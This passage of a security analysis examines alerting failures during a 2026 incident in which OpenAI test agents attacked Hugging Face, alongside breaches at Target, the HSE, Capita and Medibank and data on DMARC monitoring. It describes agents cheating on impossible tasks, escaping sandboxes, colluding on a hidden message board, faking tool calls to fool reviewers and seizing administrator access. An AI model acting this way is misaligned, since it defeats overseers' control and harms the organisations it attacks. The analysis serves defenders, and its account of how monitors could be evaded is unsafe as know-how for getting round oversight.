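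Reporting works best when harm builds up over hours or days. Li and colleagues found that the most common attack in the cloud systems they studied was cryptojacking, in which an intruder uses someone else's computers to mine cryptocurrency. If the stolen computing time costs $20 an hour, waiting 57 minutes for an analyst costs about $19. Reporting also suits cases where an agent writes insecure code that colleagues will review before release.

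Long intrusions also leave time to respond. Li and colleagues analysed a sample of 596 alerts, in which most attacks ended within four hours but a few lasted up to a month. Kutscher reports a median of 14 days between the start of an intrusion and its discovery, and 122 days for espionage. In intrusions this long, a prompt response to an early alert could have prevented much of the later activity. However, the intruders Kutscher describes stayed so long partly because nobody had noticed them, so the figures do not show that alerts would have worked.

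Suppose an alert waits 57 minutes in a queue and takes 15 minutes to investigate, so the response comes after 72 minutes. If harm builds up evenly, a four-hour attack will have done 30% of its damage by then, and a 14-day intrusion about 0.4%. An alert about a possible four-hour attack should therefore page someone, while a ticket may be enough for waste that builds up over weeks, provided somebody reads the tickets every day.

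## The alerts before and during the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

The Hugging Face intrusion was slow enough that people could have prevented much of the harm. OpenAI's security staff investigated a first alert about two weeks before the intrusion began. Inside Hugging Face, the agents took 44 hours to get from the first leaked file to the company's source code. Detectors at both companies raised alerts, but Hugging Face did not cut the agents off until 13 July, and OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests the agents came from until 19 July.

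The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full hacking ability. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a package server OpenAI hosted internally.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August 2026, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could use Artifactory to leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

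The two outside accounts differ slightly on why the agents then attacked Hugging Face. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces a summary in which Hugging Face describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research, read about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts with the help of AI. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

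Most of the times below come from OpenAI's report. The time of the restart comes from Wijk and colleagues, and two of the times for events inside Hugging Face come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Before or after the first leak from Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI receives a port-sweep alert, and the test continues | About 2 weeks before |
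| 5 July, 19:50 | OpenAI opens a security incident and later shuts down Artifactory | 5 days 9 hours before |
| 7 July, about 21:00 | Agents start work in the restarted tests | 3 days 8 hours before |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet | 3 days 5 hours before |
| 9 July | OpenAI's network controls deny an agent's outbound connection | About 2 days before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production server leaks its settings | – |
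| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server | 11 hours after |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Agents gain administrator access to several clusters | 18 hours after |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action by the agents | 2 days 10 hours after |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI receives an alert about its own systems | 8 days 7 hours after |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests | 8 days 13 hours after |
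| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | About 9 days after |

### The port sweep on 27 June

On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services it can connect to. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop.

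It isn't clear who decided that the test could go on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff "determined" that it could. OpenAI used the word "advised", which suggests that someone else may have had the final say.

The advice had some basis, because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, which makes a port sweep less surprising there than it would be from an agent that processes invoices. But OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, and its responders had just found that they were not.

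The responders had explained the port sweep without establishing what else the agents had done, and they also seem to have missed the most serious activity. At 20:15 UTC on 26 June, before the alert, agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory, and within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. OpenAI describes finding this kind of evidence only on 5 July. If the responders had checked Artifactory's user list on 27 June, they would probably have found two accounts that no employee had created.

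Stopping that one run might not have prevented the intrusion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that began on or after 7 July, and they used a different flaw and a new message board. Keeping ExploitGym switched off until someone understood the earlier message board would probably have prevented the intrusion.

An even earlier sign came around 26 May, when an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's report mentions no response to this.

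### The shutdown on 5 July and the restart

The agents kept using Artifactory so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. A monitoring alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found an unauthorised administrator account and plugins that let the agents run commands on the server. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running at 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident.

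OpenAI thus acted much more forcefully after an outage than after the port sweep, although the agents had administrator access for all eight days in between. An outage stops other people's work, so someone has to fix it.

OpenAI dealt with the known flaw by removing the password that all the agents shared, blocking the vulnerable parts of the server and restricting the requests that agents could make. But the leaders in charge of detection and response did not know about the message board or appreciate its importance, even though their on-call staff had identified it on 27 June.

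On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. They were evidence that the repairs worked, and probably also that agents were still looking for a way out.

OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, the rebuild had erased every message on the old board, so the new agents had to start again. They reached the internet about three hours after the first of them began work, and they had a new message board within 19 hours. OpenAI had closed one route, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a shared server. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model has solved. The internal research model behind most of the attack had also been partly trained while the earlier board existed, so it may have already learned to look for a message board before OpenAI restarted it.

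### Two weeks without an alert at OpenAI

On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the machine hosting its sandbox tried to connect to the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

Refusing the connection was correct, but it should also have triggered a high-priority alert. A sandboxed agent has no legitimate reason to control the host machine, and another agent had also taken over a host machine earlier that day. OpenAI's report mentions no alert about either takeover or the refused connection, and it lists no alerts at all between 5 and 19 July.

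The agents' activity gave monitors plenty to detect. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' written reasoning was explicit, with one writing "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" on finding it.

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it had concentrated them on internal coding agents rather than on research tests. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they worked hard on ways to fake or edit those transcripts. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such scorer.

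At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, because so many were unlikely to have run out of budget together. OpenAI's report describes no decision to stop them that night, so this was probably an accident. The agents' recorded actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July. Because of this probable accident, the speed at which the attack faded is a poor measure of either company's response.

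### The weekend at Hugging Face

At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, one of Hugging Face's production servers processed a dataset that an agent had prepared and returned its own settings, including working credentials. Within 26 minutes, the agents had posted credentials on their message board. They ran their first command on a server at 16:07, took full control of a machine at 19:53 and had administrator access to several clusters by 22:43. Over the day, they averaged more than five actions a minute.

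Several of Hugging Face's security tools, including its SIEM, produced signals, but many were weak on their own. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* explains that after the first break-in, the agents mostly used genuine credentials and permissions that the company had granted too broadly. They also sent commands and stolen data through well-known public websites, including Hugging Face's own, so a filter based on a site's reputation would let the traffic through. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the forum user skybrian reproduces the company's explanation that thousands of failed attempts made the few successful ones hard to spot.

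Hugging Face published its full account, *Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July, and summaries of it disagree about what went wrong next. According to noze, nobody correlated the activity while the attack was under way. trackr.live reports that the detection system correlated the activity but did not raise the alert's criticality or call the on-call team. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* and *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work*, by Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, agree with trackr.live.

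The evidence suggests that the failure was in the alert's severity rating rather than in the correlation of signals. Hugging Face's post of 16 July says that correlated signals led to the detection, which would have been impossible without correlation. Even noze adds that the alert's criticality was not raised as it should have been. The system apparently combined the signals into one finding but rated it too low to wake anyone.

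The same post, published on a Thursday, dates the detection and response to "earlier this week", which suggests that people began to act on Monday 13 July. The last recovered action came at 14:14 that day, almost 58 hours after the first leak and after the security team had cut the agents' network access. Some of the remaining agents mistook the cut-off for a technical fault. One got an error that usually means a service is overloaded, and decided to wait for the service to recover.

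How much a page would have saved depends on when the system connected the signals, and on what the company most wanted to protect:

- **The first credentials** reached the other agents within 26 minutes. Even a responder whom the system had paged at the moment of the leak would have struggled to investigate and revoke them in time.
- **Control of the clusters** took until Saturday night. If a page had gone out when the agents ran their first command at 16:07, the responder would have had nearly four hours before they took over a machine, and more than six and a half before they had administrator access to several clusters.
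- **The source code** left at 00:50 on Monday. A responder who opened the alert on Sunday afternoon could still have prevented that.

An ordinary on-call rota could therefore have limited this intrusion. Each action took the agents seconds, but they needed thousands of actions, most of which failed.

Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change would not have helped in July unless the system had rated the finding as high severity. Hugging Face says it also improved its detection, which may include how the system rates severity.

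### How OpenAI discovered its role

OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, after the monitoring tool detected unusual requests to the systems that control identities and access. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI treats this activity as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Its report lists no alert triggered by the Hugging Face attack itself.

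Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. They also took control of a host machine and created a new administrator account. Three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent solved its assigned task by writing a working exploit, as the test required.

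On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found OpenAI's server name and the same storage account, so Hugging Face might have connected the intrusion to OpenAI even if the alert on 19 July had never fired.

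Even after that, OpenAI took days to shut everything down. It reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving that family of research models, but on 29 July it found one more version still running.

Reuters reported on the delay in *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), a month before OpenAI published these details. The article cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it. In the version carried by Calcalist, two people said OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July, at least a week after the first signs of trouble. In a statement to Reuters, quoted by skybrian in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI called the hack unprecedented and an important moment for AI safety.

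OpenAI's August report supports the central claim and shows a longer delay. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet on 8 July, 12 days before the company linked them to Hugging Face. The report gives a different account of the discovery, though. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the post, but as a customer worried about its own data. The alert of 19 July started the investigation that found the link.

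OpenAI failed to notice the attack on Hugging Face, but its staff had seen agents break the rules in May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The company concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

### No alert, an unread alert and an alert that changed nothing

The incident contains three different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

OpenAI apparently had no alert from 8 to 13 July. Better detection would have helped, and some of it would have been simple, such as an alert whenever the network refuses a connection from a machine that hosts sandboxes.

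Hugging Face's detectors worked, but their finding did not reach anyone who could act on it until the weekend was nearly or completely over. Hugging Face needed to give that finding a higher rating. More detection might have made the problem worse by adding to the noise. OpenAI had a similar problem inside its security organisation, where the leaders who handled the shutdown on 5 July had not received the information that on-call staff learned on 27 June.

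When the alert fired on 27 June, competent people investigated it promptly and let the activity continue. A rule that a test stops when its agents leave their assigned environment, whether or not the on-call staff think it necessary, might have helped. A better detector or a faster page would not have changed their decision. Staffing was not the problem either, since responders looked into each of OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, even though all three fell on a weekend.

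The restart on 7 July combined two of these failures. The people who approved it had an alert and acted on it, but they did not know the most important fact their colleagues had found.

Automatic blocking would have been at most a partial solution to these problems. A block on port sweeps would have stopped the sweep on 27 June but would not have affected the message board. The agents wrote their early messages using ordinary requests and a password that OpenAI had given them, so a detector would have had to recognise that permitted requests together amounted to forbidden communication.

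The block on 9 July worked, but the agent found another way out. Ending its session then would have stopped only that agent, and others had already been on the internet for more than a day.

Automatic isolation had a better chance of working at Hugging Face. If the system had cut off the affected servers as soon as it connected the signals, the agents would have lost their foothold, and Hugging Face would have lost the previews and searches those servers provide until someone checked the servers. The isolation would have had to be broad, because a system that removed one compromised program at a time would have fallen behind. The agents eventually ran code on 41 servers, and on 11 machines, according to trackr.live, they set up programs that restarted themselves after deletion.

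### Would OpenAI's newer safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI makes two claims about safeguards that were not running during these tests. One concerns auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model examines tool calls before they run if they need elevated permissions. If a call looks risky, the reviewer asks the user or blocks it.

OpenAI ran auto-review on recordings of some of the agents involved. Its report says in one passage that the reviewer would have flagged "a multitude" of the dangerous actions, and in a later passage that it flagged "most of the dangerous actions in each tested rollout" (a rollout is the record of one agent's run). The second claim is much stronger, since a multitude can still be a small minority. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't give the number of recordings, the share of actions flagged, or how often the reviewer flagged agents that were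 doing nothing wrong.

That last figure matters a great deal in a hacking test, where the assigned work also looks dangerous. OpenAI notes that another of its production safeguards, a set of filters for hacking requests, would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe, presumably whether the models had answered honestly or cheated. A safeguard that flags everything in the test cannot show a responder which agents have gone outside it. OpenAI had switched the filters off because they would have prevented it from measuring the models' abilities.

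Like a report-only trial, a recording can't show what the agents would have done after a block. These agents were unusually persistent and shared what they learned. If auto-review had stopped 95% of attempts, which is far more than "most" requires, and each of the 700 attacking agents had tried once, about 35 would have succeeded. Any of them could have posted the method for the rest to copy.

Some agents had also learned to disguise their tool calls. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. A reviewer that saw only the displayed command could have unknowingly approved the hidden one. These fakes were small, obvious tests, and the setup steps stayed visible, so a reviewer might have caught the agents at that stage.

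OpenAI reported the same day that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. The two reports may describe different logs, but a company that relies on an automated reviewer needs to know which logs the agents can alter.

OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The timing is plausible, since the agents reached the internet 76 hours before the first leak from Hugging Face and had a new message board 60 hours before it. The monitor would also have had plenty of evidence to find, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, although they tried hard to fake their tool calls.

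The claim is still a prediction made with hindsight, because OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. OpenAI has not published a test of the claim or the number of false pages the system would have sent. Wijk and colleagues could not determine whether the claim is correct, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and planned fixes, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

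False alarms might not have been a problem during the incident itself. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board would have been 4% of them, a very high base rate. A monitor that caught them all and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would have produced 1,200 correct flags and 288 false ones. But in a week when the same number of agents ran and none misbehaved, it would have produced 300 flags, all of them false. After weeks of this, the people reading the flags would have been used to dismissing them by the time the real ones arrived in July.

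The more serious difficulty is that a page sent more than a day before the breach would have concerned the message board, the internet access or the takeover of the host machines. The agents did not find the Hugging Face credentials they shared on the board until 09:41 on 10 July, 19 hours before the first leak. OpenAI's responders had already learned of a message board and a way through the network on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and had let the run continue.

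An extra day's warning would have helped only if the person who received it had decided differently. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a page about it was a false positive. The responders on 27 June could not have shown that, because they had confirmed that the agents were misusing Artifactory.

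## What security teams assume when a detector only reports

OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June that the test was still running when they advised that it did not need to stop. In other intrusions, people seem to have believed that a product, a colleague or a supplier was dealing with the attacker when none of them was.

When a detector only reports, security teams may assume that it also blocks, or that a rule on a list of defences prevents the behaviour it describes. They may expect someone to read every alert and have the authority to act on it. They may also assume that another team or company is watching, and that report-only mode is temporary.

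Investigators have documented cases in which most of these assumptions were false. The evidence is weakest for the assumption about authority, and the best figures on temporary modes come from email rather than from agents. It is harder to establish how many teams hold these assumptions, because investigators usually record what a detector did and seldom what people expected it to do. Most of the documented cases also involve human attackers, so they show how organisations handle alerts but not how little time an agent leaves them to respond.

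### Target's alerts in 2013

In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from the US retailer Target. The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press and expert accounts, without a forensic investigation of its own.

By 30 November, the thieves had infected most of Target's tills with software that copied card data, and that day they installed a program on a Target server to move the data out of the network. A FireEye detection product sent an urgent alert about this program, and sent more when the thieves updated it around midnight on 2 December. Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. The data began to leave on 2 December, but Target did not start investigating until 12 December, when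 the US Justice Department warned it about suspicious card activity. The company then removed nearly all the malware within three days.

FireEye's product could also delete malware automatically, but Target's security team had switched that function off, according to two people who audited the product's performance after the breach. Two security experts quoted in NDTV's *Target declined to act on early alerts of cyber breach*, a Reuters story, said the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the product sometimes mistook harmless data for malware and could halt a company's email and web traffic. Edward Kiledjian, the security chief of another FireEye customer, said in MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014) that security teams typically want "that last decision point". He warned that keeping it puts pressure on the team to find and clean infected computers quickly.

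In the Target breach, the first FireEye alert came about two days before any card data left the company's network. A person who responded within a day could have prevented nearly all the harm, so the breach is a poor example of an attack too fast for report-only mode.

Automatic deletion might also have prevented the theft, as the original Bloomberg Businessweek investigation suggested. But the tills were already infected, and the thieves replaced their program twice within three days. If FireEye had deleted one version, the thieves might have found another that it missed.

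Target's team presumably knew that the product was only reporting, since they had chosen that setting. The Senate staff wrote that the team did not react to the alerts, but Target said that its team had evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". Target's account is first-hand, and it makes the case more like OpenAI's decision in June than like an alert nobody read.

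### When an installed detector lets the attack continue

In March 2021, an employee of Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), opened a malicious spreadsheet. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned, reports that on 31 March the antivirus software on the employee's computer detected two tools that ransomware groups often use. The software was set to monitor mode, so it did not block them. On 14 May, the attacker encrypted systems across the health service, and the HSE shut down all its IT.

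The detection came 44 days before the ransomware, and investigators found no significant activity by the attacker for five of the weeks in between. As at Target, people had plenty of time to act on the report.

The US health department, HHS, later listed as one lesson that the HSE had "over-relied" on its antivirus tool to detect and prevent threats. That judgement is about the HSE's defences as a whole, and it does not show that anyone at the HSE believed this computer's antivirus was in block mode.

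One hospital in the same attack provides clearer evidence of a false belief. On 10 May, antivirus software at what PwC calls Hospital C detected an attack tool on two systems but failed to quarantine the files. When the hospital asked its security supplier whether it should be concerned, the supplier replied that the risk was low because the antivirus had dealt with the threat. The hospital did not open an investigation, and four days later the ransomware ran there too.

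Changing a setting from monitor to block would not have corrected that mistake, because the software apparently did try to act. Someone had to check the two machines to see that the files were still there.

A partial response can be just as misleading, because a log can accurately record an automatic response while the attacker is still connected. On 22 March 2023, a device at the British outsourcing company Capita downloaded a malicious file. According to the data protection regulator's announcement, *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (ICO, 2025), Capita's systems raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes and took some automated action. But Capita did not quarantine the device for another 58 hours, and the attacker used that time to exploit its systems.

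### Defences on a list

Target's chief financial officer told the Senate that the company had "multiple layers of protection", including malware detection and "intrusion detection and prevention capabilities". Target had also earned certification under the payment card industry's security standard two months before the attack. The Senate staff concluded that these steps were "obviously not sufficient".

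Everything on that list may have been true. Target had the products, and at least two of them detected the thieves' activity. But the list didn't include the products' settings, so a reader couldn't have learned from it that automatic deletion was off. The case shows that a company can have a certificate and a list of controls and still be breached. Target's managers may plausibly have taken the list as proof that the products would prevent a breach, but no account of the breach establishes that they did.

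Companies can make the same mistake with rules for agents. Security teams often compare their rules with a catalogue of attack techniques and mark a technique as covered if any rule matches it. A company that adopted Elastic's 22 rules for cloud accounts and Kubernetes could mark all the behaviours they detect as covered. But all 22 are detection rules, so adopting them would not let the company block any of those behaviours.

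A more useful list has separate columns for techniques that a rule blocks, techniques that page someone, and techniques that only leave a record. The last column will probably be the longest, which may be why teams so often merge them.

### Whether anyone reads the alerts, and what they can do

Some alerts probably go unread in every queue described so far, and the breaches confirm that this happens. *Target ignored its own warning system* (Dissent, 2014), a post on a blog that tracks data breaches, compares Target with another US retailer, Neiman Marcus, where hackers set off almost 60,000 alarms. Staff there ignored the alarms, believing they were false positives. The alert at Target had the generic name "malware.binary". The experts in the Reuters story thought Target probably received hundreds of such alerts a day, though neither had seen its figures.

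Capita aimed to respond to alerts within one hour but took 58, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq, which adds that its SOC was understaffed. The attack began on a Wednesday, so a weekend does not explain the delay. The target described what Capita intended and was a poor guide to how long its alerts actually waited.

There is much less evidence against the assumption that whoever reads the alert can stop the activity. Target's monitoring team in Bangalore received the FireEye alerts and passed them to headquarters in Minneapolis. The published accounts do not specify whether the Bangalore analysts could disconnect a server themselves. If they could not, Target had put its round-the-clock staff in the wrong place. It is also unclear who had final authority at OpenAI on 27 June. Lemon found that 44% of organisations separate detection from response, which makes gaps in authority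 likely but does not show how often those gaps let an attack continue.

A person can also have the authority to act and not use it. Darktrace's *Phantom Footprints* (2026) describes a December 2025 attack on a customer in the education sector. Darktrace's software learns what is normal on a network and can restrict a device that departs from it. This customer ran it in "Human Confirmation Mode", in which the software recommends a response and the security team has to apply it.

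On 4 December, a device on the customer's network connected to a suspicious server and, less than two minutes later, downloaded a malicious program. Darktrace's software recommended blocking the connection, but nobody applied the block. Two days later the device downloaded more malicious files. The software recommended limiting it to the behaviour of similar devices, then blocking all its outbound traffic. The team did not apply these measures in time either, and the device began making repeated connections that suggested an attacker was controlling it.

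The name of the mode could easily mislead a manager. Defensive actions wait for a human to confirm them, and the attack can continue in the meantime. If nobody answers, the effect is the same as in report-only mode. Darktrace does not explain why the team didn't act. The analysts may never have seen the recommendations, or may have seen them and disagreed.

Darktrace claims that with automatic response switched on, its software would have blocked the connections and made the malware useless. Darktrace is a vendor judging what its own product would have done, in a case it chose to publish. Its *How AI uncovered Outlaw's secret crypto mining operation* makes the same kind of claim about an older attack. The software would very likely have blocked the address it had identified. But the files that arrived two days later came from other addresses, and Darktrace found no indication that some of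 them were connected to the first program, so the early block might have stopped one infection and left the device open to the next.

### When another team or company is watching

In the HSE attack, outsiders raised the alarm. On 12 May 2021, two days before the ransomware ran, a hospital that PwC's report calls Hospital A noticed malicious activity. It hired investigators, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and asked the HSE about two network addresses, which belonged to the HSE's own servers. The HSE investigated and wrongly concluded that the activity had started at the hospital.

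On 13 May, the HSE's security supplier emailed the HSE security team about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, dating back to 7 May. The team asked colleagues to restart the servers. The ransomware ran at about 1 a.m. the next day.

Ireland's Department of Health received a similar warning from its supplier on 13 May. The department called in responders, who installed additional detection and response software on most of its systems, and this blocked the ransomware on nearly all of them. Suppliers had warned both organisations, but the warning helped only the department, which treated it as the start of an emergency.

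The Australian Information Commissioner's *Concise Statement* (2024), filed in court against the health insurer Medibank, alleges that Medibank and its service provider were both responsible for security alerts that neither appropriately triaged or escalated. Medibank's endpoint software sent the alerts to a shared IT security email address on 24 and 25 August 2022. Over the next seven weeks, an attacker copied about 520 gigabytes of data, including customers' health claims. Medibank's security team took up a high-severity alert on 11 October, but did not know until at least 16 October that the attacker had taken customer data.

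These are allegations, and the filing does not explain what each company thought the other was doing, but a shared mailbox makes it easy for each to assume that the other has read the message. Companies that use agents have even more parties to rely on, since the model's developer, the cloud provider and an outside SOC may each see part of what an agent does.

### How long monitoring modes last

Teams usually intend report-only mode as a trial. No one has published figures on how many rules for AI agents ever leave it, but public measurements of an email security control go back almost a decade.

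The owner of an email domain can publish a DMARC record, which tells other mail systems what to do with messages that falsely claim to come from that domain. Under the policy "none", the receiving system delivers the message as it otherwise would and can send the owner a report. Under "quarantine", it treats the message as spam, and under "reject", it refuses the message. Owners are supposed to start at "none", use the reports to find all their legitimate senders, and then move to a stricter policy. The guidance site DMARC Report allows 90 days or more for the first stage.

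Many domains never seem to move beyond "none", DMARC's report-only policy. In January 2017, according to *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), 76% of valid DMARC records among a million popular sites used it. In July 2026, Berezin, in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, counted 458,467 domains with a DMARC record in a similar list. Of these, 46.9% applied "quarantine" or "reject" to all their mail, a share that had fallen slightly over the previous month. The other 53% were still at "none" or enforced only in part. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) covered a far wider set of domains, of which only 3% had a record, and found about 50% of those records at "none".

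These counts are snapshots, and a steady share could conceal a lot of movement. Old domains might switch to enforcement while newcomers take their place at "none". Figures from the email security company EasyDMARC allow a rough test. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found valid records on 29.1% of the 1.8 million most popular domains in 2023 and on 52.1% in early 2026. DMARC Report gives the split between policies:

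| | 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domains with a valid record | About 524,000 | 937,931 |
| Enforcing ("quarantine" or "reject") | 233,249 | 411,935 |
| Monitoring ("none") | About 291,000 | 525,996 |
| Monitoring, as a share of records | About 55% | 56% |

About 414,000 domains gained a record between the two counts. Even if all of them were at "none" in 2026, the other 112,000 monitoring domains would have to come from the 291,000 that were already monitoring in 2023. At least 39% of that earlier group would therefore still have been monitoring in 2026. This assumes that the list contained the same domains both times and that no owner removed or weakened a policy. Lists of popular domains change constantly, so the result is only an estimate, but it suggests that domains often stay at "none" for a long time.

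Some of these domains have a report-only policy that sends their owners no reports. Berezin found that 58,064 domains had published exactly the same minimal record, which contains no address for reports, and another 32,682 had published it without the final semicolon. Together they make up a fifth of all the records. Berezin thinks people copied the record to satisfy a checklist and never looked at it again.

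Better-staffed organisations do move from monitoring to enforcement. Among the 100,000 most popular domains, 64.0% of those with a DMARC record enforce it, according to an Internet Society article. EasyDMARC (2026) reports that more than 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, enforce, while just over half of the fast-growing private companies on the Inc. 5000 list are still monitoring. EasyDMARC, which sells a service for moving to enforcement, attributes some of the delay to companies' use of many outside services to send email.

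The analogy with agents has limits. A forged email mostly harms the person who receives it, so the domain's owner has less reason to act than a company whose own agent might leak its data. Google and Yahoo began to require DMARC records from bulk senders in 2024 but accepted a policy of "none", which gave many owners a reason to publish a record and stop there. Most of the million domains also have no security team. The figures show that a monitoring mode can last for years when nobody has to revisit it, but we can't use them to predict what share of a company's agent rules will stay in report-only mode that long.

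### Obsidian Security's case against report-only mode

Obsidian Security, which sells software that enforces rules on AI agents, argues in *Why Report-Only AI Security Fails at Machine Speed* (2026) that when a tool only reports, enforcement is left to the person reading its dashboard, who now acts too late.

The argument depends on timing. In Obsidian's example, an agent chooses a tool 200 milliseconds after it receives a request, calls a company system at half a second, has the data at two seconds and passes it on within five. Obsidian says most such sequences take under ten seconds and chains of several agents take under a minute, while triage takes minutes to hours. It adds that report-only rules create work without reducing it, because the same misconfigured agent triggers the same alert every time it runs.

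Obsidian accepts report-only mode for tuning a new rule and considers 30 to 90 days reasonable. After that, every rule should have a plan to enforce, escalate or retire it. A team should delete any rule that has spent a year in report-only mode without such a plan.

The timing argument is correct for an agent that sends out a secrets file, and the threshold calculation leads to the same conclusion. But Obsidian gives the duration of one sequence of actions, and an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face may need thousands of such sequences. An alert that comes too late to stop the first theft can still prevent later ones.

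Some rules should also stay report-only after 90 days. A rule that matches every unusual outbound connection would work terribly as an automatic block, but a system that correlates signals may need its reports to detect an attack. Rules that run on logs after the event cannot block it, and reporting remains the less disruptive choice where harm is slow or easy to undo.

A fixed number of days is also an awkward measure of readiness, because a trial's evidence depends on how many harmless actions the rule has been tested against. A rule against deleting backups might not match anything in 90 days. It makes no noise if it never fires, and a single match could matter more than all the other alerts, though Obsidian would call the rule noise if it stayed in report-only mode for a year without a plan.

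Obsidian's own conditions for enforcement support the same conclusion. It says a company should first have an inventory of its agents and what they can actually reach, a low false-positive rate for the risk in question, and a way to reverse a mistaken block. If those conditions are not met on day 90, the rule should not start blocking on day 91. In August 2026, Obsidian could enforce rules itself only on Claude and Microsoft Copilot. For other platforms, including Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex, it offered visibility and policy, with enforcement still to come.

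The deadline is still a good idea if it requires a decision without dictating what that decision is. DMARC's guidance also describes monitoring as a stage of about 90 days, but nobody enforces a deadline, and hundreds of thousands of domains have stayed in monitoring.

### Checks that expose a false assumption

Each of these assumptions is cheap to test before an intrusion. A team can start with a list of its rules that records what each one did when somebody last tried it, next to what its setting promises. Part of such a list might look like this:

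| Rule | Setting | Result of the last test | Where the alert went | Next decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uploads a secrets file | Block | Blocked on one coding agent, went through on another | Page to the on-call analyst | Overdue |
| Agent deletes a backup | Ask the user | Paused until the user answered | Chat channel | In 30 days |
| Agent scans the network | Report only | Alert arrived after six minutes | Ticket queue | After 30,000 harmless actions |
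| Agent opens an unusual connection | Report only | No alert | Nowhere | Repair now |

The middle column matters most because it would have shown Hospital C that its antivirus had detected a file and left it in place.

To fill in that column, the team needs a harmless test that follows an alert until it reaches a person. For example, it can create a secrets file of invented passwords and have an agent in a test session send it to an address the company controls. The on-call staff aren't told about the test, though one manager knows. The team records when the rule matched, when the alert arrived, when someone opened it and when someone ended the session. Pressing a product's "send test alert" button is much less informative because it bypasses the rule and usually the person who would respond.

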